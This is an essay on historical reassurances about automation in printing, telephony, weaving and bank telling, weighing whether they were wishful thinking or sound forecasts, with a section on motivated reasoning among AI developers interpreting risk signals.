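# How occupations reassured themselves about automation, and what happened to them

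## What the occupations claimed, and how to tell whether a claim held

A reassurance about automation is a public claim, made by or to the members of an occupation, that a machine will not take their work or their livelihood. When machines have threatened skilled occupations, the workers, and often their employers, have made such claims and given reasons for them. Some reassurances held for decades, others failed within a few years, and a few came true for reasons nobody had offered. They may have been wishful thinking, sensible forecasting, or bargaining over pay and control, and the evidence for each reading comes mostly from four occupations.

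Compositors, the printers who set type, arranged metal letters by hand until the 1880s, one at a time and backwards (Library of Congress, 2022). The Linotype, in use from 1887, let one operator at a keyboard cast a whole line of type as a single piece.

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. Dial switching, which let callers make the connection themselves, goes back to a patent Almon Strowger obtained in 1891. A few small independent companies adopted it first. AT&T, which dominated American telephony, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919 (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*).

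Machine translation began in the 1950s, when researchers showed that a computer could translate a few selected Russian sentences into English. It took decades to become useful. Many translators now do post-editing, correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch.

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In the 2010s, software trained on large sets of labelled images became a serious rival at parts of that task.

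### Six reassurances that recur

Tailors, servants and theatre musicians heard or made reassurances too, and across all these trades the same six claims keep coming back.

- The machine cannot do the core of the work. Around 1890 a printing trade paper observed that printers were not much alarmed, as "no machine has yet been devised that can think", a remark that survives in the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *October 12*, an entry in a calendar of printing history. The Linotype could not think either. Its operator did the thinking, several times faster than by hand, so a true premise left open how many printers a newspaper would need.
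- The machine will take only the drudgery. In 1860 a newspaper promised young women in domestic service that a new washing machine would "lighten the labor" and replace none of them, as the World Economic Forum's *Automation anxiety dates back to the late 16th century* recounts. How much comfort there is in this depends on how much of the paid day is drudgery.
- Cheaper output will mean more work. "The machines will surely make more work for workmen," the New York printer Theodore De Vinne declared in 1889, in a statement that the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *May 26* reprints. De Vinne conceded that the machine works and that it may throw a man out of work for a time. The forecast is about buyers.
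- Only a skilled member of the trade can run the machine. In 1889 the International Typographical Union, the American printers' union, directed that "practical printers" must operate typesetting machines. This is a demand as much as a prediction. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, doubted that the union was sure of it: had its members really believed that nobody else could run a Linotype profitably, they would have had no reason to keep restricting apprentices' use of it.
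- Customers or the law will insist on a person. Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, predicted in 1931 that "the public will tire of mechanical music" in cinemas, as Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* reports. Employers could believe something similar. Early telephone companies regarded their business as a personal service with the operator at its centre, according to an economic history article from the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US Federal Reserve. The legal version rests on licensing rules, such as those that reserve medical diagnosis to doctors.
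- The change will take longer than a career. Rodney Brooks, whose company built a factory robot called Baxter, suggested that it might be 30 years before robots cooked fast food, in an interview with Kelly (2012), in *Better Than Human*. A cook of forty can take that as a job for life. A cook of twenty cannot.

Speakers often combine several of these in a sentence or two. In April 1920 two AT&T engineers, Bancroft Gherardi and Harry Charlesworth, explained dial switching to the staff in Bell Telephone News, a company magazine. They wrote that the company would no longer need to add operators in such large numbers, but that the growth of the system and the calls that still needed a person "will evidently require the services of our operators". This was more reassuring for women already working as operators than for those hoping to be hired in a few years.

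Kelly drew up a comic list of such claims, the "Seven Stages of Robot Replacement". It starts with a worker who insists that no robot could possibly do the job, then retreats by steps (the robot needs me when it breaks down, the robot needs me to train it, that was a boring job anyway) and ends up in a new job, glad that no robot could possibly do this one. The joke is that the worker is wrong at every stage. Whether real workers were wrong that regularly depends a good deal on what one counts.

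### Yardsticks

The most obvious measure is the number of jobs, either in the whole economy or in the occupation itself. In the 1960s a US national commission on automation concluded that "technology destroys jobs, but not work", a line that *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) quotes with approval. *AI and the Economy* (2026) similarly argues that technology often destroys particular jobs without permanently reducing the total demand for labour, though it leaves open whether AI will follow the pattern. This is little comfort to a compositor who loses a trade at fifty, so this section counts jobs in the occupation itself.

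Barnett, an American economist who studied the introduction of four machines in the printing, stonecutting and glass bottle trades, distinguished between potential and actual displacement, meaning the loss of workers' tasks or jobs to a machine. Potential displacement is the loss that would have occurred if customers had kept buying the same amount. To estimate it for the Linotype, Barnett multiplied the number of machines in use by the number of hand compositors whose output one machine matched. He then adjusted the result upward because many machines ran two or three shifts, and downward because machine operators worked a shorter day. Actual displacement was far smaller, partly because cheaper typesetting led publishers to print more.

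Beyond the head count, four more yardsticks matter:

- The fate of incumbents, the people already in the occupation when the machine arrived.
- Openings for newcomers, who would have entered it later. The union's restrictions on apprentices kept the new machines for displaced hand compositors, so protection for incumbents came at the newcomers' expense.
- Pay and conditions for those who remain. Barnett looked at hours, regularity of work and strain as well as wages, and found even wages hard to compare, because hand compositors had earned by the piece and machine operators earned by time.
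- The number of years over which one judges. AT&T had more than 350,000 operators at the peak in the late 1940s, according to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, so the engineers' words of 1920 looked sound for almost thirty years.

An invented trade shows how much these can differ. Suppose 1,000 people colour maps by hand, ten maps a day each. A machine arrives that lets one person colour forty, and the trade's newspaper tells its readers that cheaper maps will mean more work for colourists. Over ten years the price falls and sales rise from 10,000 maps a day to 48,000, which takes 1,200 colourists. If sales had stayed the same, 250 people could have done all the work, so the potential displacement was 750 jobs, but the trade gained 200. However, the firms prefer to train young people on the machine, and most of the original colourists leave. Fifteen years later, a better machine has doubled each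 person's output again, while sales have stopped growing.

| | Before the machine | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourists at work | 1,000 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Of these, people from before the machine | 1,000 | 400 | 50 |
| Of these, people who joined later | 0 | 800 | 550 |
| Hourly pay | $20 | $18 | $18 |

By the number of jobs, the newspaper was still right at year ten. Most of its original readers would disagree, since 600 of the 1,000 had gone by then. By year 25, the number of jobs no longer supported the claim either.

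The machine may not have caused all 600 departures, because people leave trades for all sorts of reasons. If 300 would have retired or moved on anyway, the machine accounts for only the other 300. Researchers therefore need a comparison group. For telephone operators, Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation* describes a comparison between operators in cities that had switched to dial and operators in cities that had not yet done so, with each also compared to working women of the same age from the same neighbourhood. The main result, in Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation*, is much like that for the map colourists. Later cohorts of young women found as much work as before, while the incumbents did worse.

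The reason a speaker gave also needs checking, because a reassurance can come true even if its reason is wrong or beside the point. Many printers kept their trade, but in Barnett's account this had little to do with the machine's inability to think. Publishers put their existing compositors in charge of the machines, and demand for print grew. The case therefore doesn't show that thinking protects a job.

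### Two traps in the record

These cases are not a random sample, because people remember the ones that made a good story. In 1930, for example, the musicians' union was paying, through its Music Defense League, for newspaper advertisements in which a robot fed instruments into a meat grinder. Trades whose members retired without successors left no such pictures, and neither did machines that inventors announced but no one bought. Writers then choose among the remembered cases. The World Economic Forum article presents its quotations as highlights. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* concentrates on cars and bank tellers, where employment grew, and finds much in history to be optimistic about. One could write a gloomy counterpart starting from the cinema musicians, most of whom lost their work within about two years, according to *Musicians vs the Talkies*, a history by Local 802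 AFM, the union's New York branch.

The quotations may overstate how calm people were, because they come from union proceedings, trade papers and company magazines, where people spoke in public and often on behalf of others. Some fear still appeared in print. The trade press that reported unworried printers also ran comic verse about a great machine that would take the printer's place, and Barnett found many complaints of displacement in the union's own journal between 1894 and 1896.

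For these reasons it would be a mistake to treat the share of reassurances that held as a success rate. This applies to the four main cases too. Radiologists became a famous example largely because people had so confidently predicted their disappearance, and Feigenbaum and Gross call AT&T "a specific case", since it was a regulated monopoly for most of the century. But we can still learn from a few well-documented cases how a reassurance comes to hold or fail.

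Hindsight can also make a claim look more foolish than it was. Printers who were unworried in 1890 did not know that the Linotype would succeed. Inventors had been building typesetting machines since at least 1822, the first year covered by Huss's *A Chronological List of Type-setting Machines and Ancillary Equipment, 1822-1925*. Their success up to 1871 had been very limited, according to History of Information's *Ringwalt typesetting article beginning*. In October 1891 the American Newspaper Publishers Association, whose members stood to save money on typesetting, tested three machines in Chicago. Its committee preferred a rival, the Rogers Typograph, and reported that the Linotype "fell far short" of what its owners and others had claimed, according to the Alexander S. Lawson Archive. By Barnett's figures, manufacturers had not yet built as many as seventy Linotypes in a year, but in 1895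 they built more than a thousand.

In 1891 the buyers' own experts also doubted the Linotype, so a printer who doubted it then had some excuse. I don't think the evidence supports extending that excuse much further.

In the same test, the Linotype set 3,082 ems an hour (an em is a unit of set type), when a hand compositor averaged no more than 1,000. It was reasonable to doubt that particular machine, but much harder to defend the belief that no machine would ever do the job.

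People who raised the alarm also overestimated the pace of automation. Congress heard testimony in 1940 that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but AT&T didn't finish until 1978. Kelly wrote in 2012 that computers had already taken over much routine X-ray analysis, but radiologists still read X-rays.

Each forecast should be judged by the evidence its author had. In the 1890s the English economist John A. Hobson pointed out that halving the price may triple or quadruple sales of one kind of goods but raise sales of another by only a fifth. Machinery will probably add jobs in the first case and remove them in the second, and nobody can work out beforehand which will happen. An impartial forecaster in 1890 should therefore have been unsure, so the confident claims need explaining, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

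### Why the record bears on AI risk

AI companies and the public now have to interpret evidence about a different danger. A risk signal is an observation, such as a test result, an incident or a trend, that should raise one's estimate of the danger from an AI system. For example, a company's engineers might find in testing that their new model can break into a secure network. The people best able to understand a risk signal often have money or careers at stake, as compositors did with the Linotype. That invites motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Nobody yet knows how things will turn out for most AI risk signals, but we do know what happened after the Linotype and the dial telephone, so we can compare it with how experts with a stake in the answer read the evidence.

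The comparison with AI companies is loose in several ways. A compositor who misjudged the Linotype suffered the consequences himself, while a company that misreads a risk signal may leave them to people who had no say. Compositors also had little to gain from exaggerating what the machine could do, whereas AI companies sell their systems' capabilities and so may not always be biased towards understating them. Only some of the six reassurances carry over easily. It is easy to imagine a developer arguing that a system cannot really do the dangerous part, that the danger is decades away, or that a skilled person will always be at the controls. The claim that cheaper output will mean more work has no obvious equivalent, although it was the reassurance that came true in several trades.

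## The view that the reassurances were wishful thinking

The simplest explanation for so much confidence is that people believed what they wanted to believe. A compositor with fifteen years in the trade wanted the Linotype to fail, so he expected it to. This doesn't account for how often people accept unwelcome facts, but psychologists have a more careful version that does.

### How a wish shapes a judgement

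In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, an influential review, the Princeton psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished two goals a person may have when reasoning. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer.

A directional goal affects people's reasoning before they reach a conclusion. They look for a justification that would persuade "a dispassionate observer", search their memory for facts and rules that might support it, and may combine these into a new theory. They feel objective because they have weighed reasons. They do not notice that they searched only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion had they wanted to. Sometimes they find too little support and accept the bad news, since people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason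 permits".

In one set of experiments, Kunda and two colleagues led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. When asked to recall their past behaviour, the people who had come to admire introversion produced more memories of being introverted, and produced them faster. Extraverts changed their view of themselves only somewhat, and still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts rated themselves.

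Two other findings in the review closely resemble reassurances about machines. David Dunning and colleagues found that people are readier to think themselves above average on a vague trait, such as sensitivity, than on a precise one, because they can define the vague trait to suit themselves. "The core of the work" is similarly vague, so a worker can always define it as whatever the machine does not yet do. Other experiments showed that when a similar person outdoes someone at an activity, the loser tends to decide that the activity never mattered much. Kelly's imaginary worker likewise decides that the lost task was boring anyway.

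People whose living is at stake may have every reason to get the answer right, but they can also lean toward the answer they hope for. In a study that Kunda describes, people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, but also liked them better than the evidence warranted. So printers' close attention to news of the machines would not show that they judged it fairly.

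According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "can I believe it?" of a claim they like and "must I believe it?" of one they dislike, a contrast that Edge's *Motivated Reasoning* singles out for its elegance. Nearly any claim passes the first test, because some evidence exists for almost everything, but few pass the second, because almost all evidence has gaps.

The Linotype ran fast in the Chicago test of 1891, but the publishers had a poor opinion of it. A compositor could ask only whether the publishers might be right, while asking of the machine's speed whether an ordinary operator would keep it up for a whole shift and how often the machine would break down. Those are sensible questions, but it is biased to ask hard questions only about the unwelcome finding.

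### Why professionals see their own field as the exception

Richard Susskind, a longtime writer on law and technology, and his son Daniel, an economist, published a related diagnosis of doctors, lawyers, accountants and others in 2015. According to *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018), a short paper with the same title as their book, such people tend to reason that their work depends on judgement, that nobody can explain how they exercise it beyond appealing to intuition and experience, and that nobody can program what nobody can explain. They conclude that their work is safe. Susskind and Susskind wrote in 2016 that most mainstream professionals expect to emerge "largely unscathed".

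The mistake, which the Susskinds call the "AI Fallacy", is to assume that a machine can equal an expert only by copying how the expert thinks. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 330 million moves a second. Kasparov could consider perhaps a hundred in a turn and could not have reduced his skill to rules, but Deep Blue did not need to copy him. The Susskinds apply the same reasoning to judgement. They argue that clients ask for it because their situation is uncertain, so a machine need only handle uncertainty better than a person does. On one narrow task, a program from Stanford identified skin cancers as accurately as leading dermatologists by matching photographs of lesions against 129,450 earlier cases.

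However, the AI Fallacy can be an honest mistake rather than wishful thinking. Richard Susskind spent much of the 1980s on expert systems, programs built from a specialist's own account of how to solve a problem, and in 1988 he helped to bring out a commercial one for lawyers. He had good reason to want capable machines. Yet he thought then that no computer would beat the world chess champion, for the same reason that professionals now give for doubting that machines can match their judgement.

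A reassurance looks less like an honest mistake if people offer it only about their own occupation. According to ABA Journal's *Perplexed about AI?*, Richard Susskind uses the term "not-us thinking" for the way most people can see the promise of AI in other professions but answer differently when asked about their own. A plain misunderstanding of computers should distort a lawyer's view of accountancy as much as a lawyer's view of law. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, because lawyers know the awkward parts of legal work at first hand and know accountancy mostly by its results. A survey that finds such a gap is therefore not enough to establish the cause.

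Professionals have a clear motive for believing their work is safe. They "have invested themselves heavily in their work", Susskind writes in a passage quoted in Legal Cheek's *Book review*, and that investment includes years of education. According to his account in Legal Futures' *Susskind*, they divide their work into tasks, pick out those that no foreseeable machine could do and, finding plenty, "feel safe". This is close to Kunda's search for a justification, since every item on the list may be true. Court lawyers, for example, point out that no robot could address a judge. Susskind agrees that this is a very long way off, but an online court could deliver the same binding decision, still from a human judge, without any speeches.

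John Flood, another legal academic, answered that Susskind had neglected the trusted adviser, who offers interpretations and connections more than outcomes. Flood may well be right about some clients. A convenient belief can still be true, so Susskind needs evidence about what clients will pay for, not just insight into lawyers' motives.

The Susskinds' own evidence consists of around a hundred interviews and many case studies, which are better sources for what professionals claim than for why they believe it. In *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?*, Susskind and Susskind (2017) also describe how Richard predicted in 1996 that lawyers and clients would communicate mainly by email. As he recalls it, the Law Society of England and Wales said that he should not be allowed to speak in public. But a society may object to a forecast for reasons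 other than disbelief. People who foresee upheaval can also misread the evidence. In the same lecture, Richard described an expectation that driverless vehicles would dominate the roads by the mid-2020s, which did not happen.

### Two readers of the same news

Suppose two people in the same trade each think there is a 20% chance that a machine will take their job. News arrives from time to time, such as a working demonstration, a first sale, or a rival firm installing the machine. Suppose each piece of news really is four times as likely if the machine will take their job as if it won't.

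Bayes' rule is the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of evidence. To apply it, the reader converts the belief to odds and multiplies them by four for each piece of news. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. One piece of news makes the odds 4 to 4, or 50%, and three make them 64 to 4, or 94%. The other reader finds some fault with each piece of news and so multiplies the odds by only 1.5 each time.

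| Signals so far | Fair reader | Discounting reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 80% | 36% |
| 3 | 94% | 46% |

The discounting reader is not stubborn. Every piece of news moves the estimate in the right direction, so this person can feel quite open-minded. But after three signals the fair reader should be looking for another trade, while the discounting reader still thinks the job a little more likely to stay than to go. It would take about ten signals to bring the discounting reader to 94%. (The sums assume that the signals are independent. If three newspapers report the same demonstration, that is one signal, and the fair reader should stop at 50%.)

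If the reassurances were wishful thinking, we would expect a worker to find a new reason for confidence whenever a machine did something the worker had said it never would. The worker would stay about as confident as before until no plausible reasons were left.

If the reassurances were wishful thinking, people's beliefs should also have depended on what they stood to gain or lose. A compositor should have been less likely to expect the Linotype to replace compositors than an equally well-informed engineer or a publisher who hoped to save on wages. The publishers' committee of 1891 fits this only in part, since it doubted the Linotype but not every machine.

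If the reassurances were wishful thinking, colleagues should also make similar mistakes, because they have the same stake in the answer and can borrow one another's arguments. Asking more of them would then not improve the answer, though it might if each were guessing independently.

### Honest readers can look the same

All of these patterns can appear without wishful thinking. Suppose a worker thinks that a machine will take the job only if it overcomes three independent obstacles, and gives it an even chance at each. The chance that it overcomes all three is 12.5%. Once the machine gets past one obstacle, an honest worker drops that argument and relies on the other two. The worker then has different reasons for the same conclusion, that the job will probably stay, but should now put the danger at 25%, and at 50% when the next obstacle falls. Kelly's list is funny because the worker's confidence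 never drops. Real quotations seldom include a figure for how sure the speaker was, so it is hard to tell from them whether the speaker's confidence dropped.

Unequal treatment of evidence does not prove wishful thinking either. The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand make this point in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020) against a large body of experiments, most of them about politics. They describe a typical case in which American partisans took a short test of reflective thinking. The experimenter told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and told others that sceptics do. People rated the test more highly when they were told that their own side scored higher.

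That need not be bias, because someone who already believes that the other side is less reflective has a reason to doubt a test that finds the opposite, much as anyone would doubt a bathroom scale that gave their weight as 20 kilos. Switching the result changed both whether the news was welcome and whether it fitted the person's prior beliefs, so the experiment cannot separate the two. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, find the same flaw in the other standard design, where researchers attribute one piece of information to a friendly or a hostile party. Kunda acknowledges that critics in the 1970s had already argued that prior beliefs could account for every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning.

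This also applies to the two readers. Someone who began at 1.3% and gave each signal its full weight would also be at 46% after three signals. Someone else might have good reason to use a factor of 1.5, as a printer might after decades of failed typesetting machines. If a confident announcement comes out in 90% of the cases where a machine will succeed and 60% of the cases where it will fail, the announcement is only 1.5 times as likely when the machine will succeed. In that case, the reader who seemed to be discounting the news has weighed it correctly.

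### Telling a wish from an honest doubt

The economist Michael Thaler got around the problem by giving people news from which a fair reader would learn nothing. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), he asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on topics such as crime and refugees. For each question, they gave a figure that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the truth was above or below their figure. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and they had to judge which.

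People had just called "above" and "below" equally likely, so neither message offered any clue about its source. Yet they rated a message that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that did not. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and again when the experiment was repeated with new people a year later. People also put more trust in messages that suited them when the question was how well they had done in the experiment, a subject closer to professional pride.

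The bias exists, but at the size Thaler measured it would not have kept anyone calm for long in the face of strong news. In Thaler's model, a motivated reasoner acts as if they had received an extra signal favouring the welcome answer. If the 9 points lie evenly on either side of 50%, that signal multiplies the odds by about 1.2. The discounting reader, who shrinks a 4 to a 1.5, in effect adds a signal of about 2.7. With a distortion of only 1.2, the same reader would have reached 90% after three signals. People may well distort evidence about their livelihood more than evidence in a quiz about crime rates, though, so the bias could have been larger than Thaler measured.

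Professionals may not be unusually good at fooling themselves, even though they are practised arguers. Tappin and colleagues tested a similar idea. In their first study, 501 Americans judged 16 political statements, saw a "true" or "false" signal for each that was right two times in three, and then judged the statements again. Those who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the answer that Bayes' rule gives, and there was little evidence that they leaned further towards their own party.

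Another approach is to study people who expect an outcome they do not want. Before the 2016 US presidential election, some Trump supporters expected Clinton to win, and some Clinton supporters expected Trump to win. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported on a study by Tappin and others of how such people responded to new polls. They changed their expectations most when a poll favoured the result they wanted, and there was little sign that they gave extra weight to polls that confirmed what they expected. This supports the wishful-thinking view, because prior beliefs cannot explain it. A similar study of workers would look at those who dread a machine and already expect it to succeed.

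The order of events offers another test, because a fair reader ends up with the same belief whatever order the information comes in. Little and Nunnari (2025) tested this with real ballot propositions in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* In one experiment, people learned which party tended to support a proposition either before or after they read the reasons for and against it, and the order made no difference to their views. In the other, people had to argue for or against the proposition, with sides assigned at random. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those who had to argue for the proposition were about 7% likelier to say they would vote for it than those who had to argue against it. When they knew their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%.

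None of these experiments involved a worker and a machine, and ballot propositions are very different from a threatened career. But researchers could run a similar experiment on professional identity by telling medical students that they will train as radiologists, some before and some after they read about image-reading software, and comparing their forecasts. Little and Nunnari's result is also relevant to the union presidents, trade editors and company engineers who made many of the historical reassurances, since they had a side to argue before they looked at the evidence. If arguing causes the bias, these speakers may have believed the reassurances more firmly than the members and employees who read them.

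We can't run experiments on past occupations, so the best substitute is to look at what people did when they stood to lose by being wrong. This is why Barnett's point about the printers' apprentice rules carries weight. Public criticism of a machine is weaker evidence of what people believed. In a 1987 experiment of Kunda's that Tappin and colleagues recount, women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They found more fault with the research than other readers did, but still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially. Printers who criticized the Linotype in their journals may also have been more worried than they sounded.

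## The view that the reassurances were good forecasts

Workers can want their jobs to survive and still have good reason to believe they will. Economists with no jobs in printing or weaving to lose have often agreed with them, and can say under what conditions the jobs should survive.

Often, though, they defend the broader claim that machines do not leave a whole country short of work. Atkinson (2016), in *Technology may disrupt occupations, but it won't kill jobs*, quotes a US labor secretary who asked in 1927 whether machinery was creating "a permanent jobless class", and replies that such fear "has always been misplaced". In Chicago Booth's *History Offers a Reassuring Message on Automation*, the economist John Cochrane recalls the typing pools, large rooms where women retyped documents before offices had copiers and word processors. The pools disappeared, but the female labour force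 grew from 20 million to 75 million.

Yet Atkinson also imagined the number of university professors falling from 1.7 million to perhaps 500,000 while unemployment stayed about the same. Reassuring a single trade requires a different argument, about that trade.

### When cheaper output means more jobs

Suppose a machine lets each worker produce A times as much. If wages stay the same, labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the saving, the price falls to 1/A of what it was. How much more people then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the amount bought when the price falls by one per cent. Call it ε. Over a large fall in price these small rises compound, and sales grow by a factor of A^ε. Each worker now makes A times as much, so the number of workers changes by a factor of

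A^ε ÷ A = A^(ε − 1)

If each worker's output quadruples (A = 4), the results are:

| Elasticity | Sales | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as many | half as many |
| 1 | 4 times as many | the same |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | twice as many |

Jobs grow if the elasticity is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school, derives the same rule and concludes from it, in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), that faster progress need not be worse for workers. If output per worker rose 16-fold instead of fourfold, an elasticity of 1.5 would quadruple the jobs, while an elasticity of 0.5 would leave a quarter of them.

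Under this rule, workers fare worse when their wages make up a small part of the price. Suppose typesetting accounts for a fifth of the cost of a newspaper. If each compositor's output quadruples, the publisher saves three-quarters of that fifth, so the paper gets only 15% cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 2, sales rise by about 38%, and the trade needs only about a third of its compositors, unless publishers also fill more pages, as they did after the Linotype.

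### Why the jobs rise and then fall

American cotton mills show both halves of the rule. During the 19th century, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so on those figures alone the mills needed more than three times as many workers. The US industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs to technology and changing demand.

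His explanation builds on an idea that the French engineer Jules Dupuit published in 1844. A household has many possible uses for cloth and buys it for every use that is worth more than the price. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal, and curtains much less. While cloth is expensive, most people go without most of these uses, so a price cut brings a flood of new purchases. Once people have their clothes, sheets and curtains, another cut brings hardly any. Bessen's estimates of the elasticity, which he calls very rough, fall accordingly:

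| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Doubling output per worker would more than double the number of cotton jobs at the 1810 figure, but cut it almost in half at the 1995 figure.

Other economists have argued that people bought more cloth because they grew richer, until they had enough. Bessen replies that income per head rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, while output per hour in cotton rose more than eight hundredfold, so falling prices probably mattered more. But his model leaves out foreign competition and substitutes, and cotton, steel and cars are unusual because each became an enormous industry. Falling prices would not have produced such a boom in a product that few people wanted in quantity.

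This partly answers Hobson, who thought nobody could work out beforehand whether machinery would add jobs. On Bessen's account, a forecaster can check whether many people want the product but cannot yet afford it. A printer in 1889 could have asked that about books and newspapers. Bessen (2019) also found, in *Automation and Jobs*, that manufacturing jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more before they began to fall. A young weaver promised work early in that period could have had it for life, though a great-grandchild given the same promise might not.

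### When the machine does only part of the job

Most machines take over some of a worker's tasks and leave the rest. If a machine does a share s of the work, each unit of output needs only 1 − s as much human labour as before, so sales must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) to keep everyone employed. That factor is 2 if the machine does 50% of the work, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

Growth on that scale has happened in weaving. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. By the formula, output had to grow fiftyfold to keep the number of weavers level, yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose. Counting only factory jobs overstates the increase somewhat, because it leaves out people who had woven at home. The remaining tasks also became more valuable. A weaver had to look after several looms at once, and in the late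 19th century weavers' wages rose sharply relative to other workers' wages.

The argument weakens as s approaches 1, because the price cannot keep falling fast enough. Suppose the machine does its share at a tenth of what people cost, firms pass on the saving, and the elasticity stays at 1.5, which is generous given how far it fell in Bessen's industries. Starting from a price of 100 and a workforce of 100:

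| Machine's share of the work | Sales growth needed to keep jobs level | New price | Actual sales growth | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 55 | 2.5 times | 123 |
| 90% | 10 times | 19 | 12 times | 121 |
| 95% | 20 times | 14.5 | 18 times | 91 |
| 99% | 100 times | 10.9 | 28 times | 28 |

Raising the machine's share of the work from 90% to 99% cuts the human work in each unit by a factor of ten, but it cuts the price by less than half, because most of the price is already the cost of the machine. Someone who watched this trade until the machine did 90% of the work would have seen only good news. At 100%, no jobs remain, however elastic demand is, as Bessen himself acknowledges.

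Bessen was not very worried about automation eliminating whole occupations in the near term, because it had hardly ever happened. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But this test is lenient, because an occupation counts as surviving even if it has lost nine-tenths of its jobs. He also set telegraph operators aside because their service became obsolete and no machine took over their tasks, though that distinction probably mattered little to the operators.

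### Bank tellers

The best-known case for partial automation is the bank teller. A Chemical Bank branch on Long Island installed the first American cash machine in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). There were about 100,000 machines by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015. They paid out cash and took deposits, which were among a teller's most common tasks. In 2011 President Obama used the machines as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers.

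Yet the number of tellers had not fallen as ATMs spread. According to Bessen, the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, and selling them financial products.

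The growth in branches didn't quite offset the cut in tellers per branch. Going from 20 tellers to 13 is a 35% cut, so banks would have needed 54% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. With 43% more, urban branches would have had about 7% fewer tellers in total. Cheaper branches were also probably not the only reason for the expansion, since in 1994 Congress made it easier for banks to open branches across state lines.

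The number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. If both are right, much of the growth came in the 1970s, before cash machines were widespread. Employment then stayed roughly steady for three decades alongside the machines, which is still far better than most people expected.

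The losses came later, from a different technology. Schickling, chief economist of the investment company Vanguard, dates the change to about 2010, when customers began banking on their phones. The share of customers who said a branch was their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% by 2025. A 2000 law that gave electronic signatures the same force as ink helped make the shift possible.

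The US had 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, according to *Tellers*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics profile last updated in August 2026. That is more than 40% below the 2010 figure. The Bureau projects a further fall of 13%, to 294,500, by 2035. It expects banks to close more branches as customers deposit cheques by phone, and the remaining branches to need fewer staff because of better cash machines and video kiosks that let one teller serve several places.

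People still cite bank telling as a job that survived automation. Letzing's February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, *Technology will take our jobs?*, called it "a profession once slated for demise that's nonetheless persisted" and noted that the United States was still expected to have more than 300,000 tellers in a decade. Six months later, the Bureau's projection was below 300,000.

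A teller who was 30 in 1980 could have relied on the reassurance until about the age of 60, but one who started in 2008 could not. When Bessen told the story in March 2015, the decline was already about five years old by Schickling's dating. His formula would not have predicted the decline, because it describes what happens when a service gets cheaper, whereas phones made the trip to the branch unnecessary.

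### The Bureau's check of 2022

In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that writers on automation had named as likely to be hurt by robots and AI, including truck drivers, fast-food workers, lawyers and telemarketers. Between 2008 and 2018, combined employment in these occupations rose by 7.5%, slightly faster than employment as a whole (6.6%) and close to the 7.8% the Bureau had projected.

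The Bureau mainly had in mind a forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers who estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk from computers within a decade or two. The Bureau compared this estimate with actual job losses, which is a little unfair because jobs at risk may not be lost. Still, it found losses far below that scale. Between 1999 and 2018, only 9% of jobs were in occupations that shrank by a quarter or more per decade.

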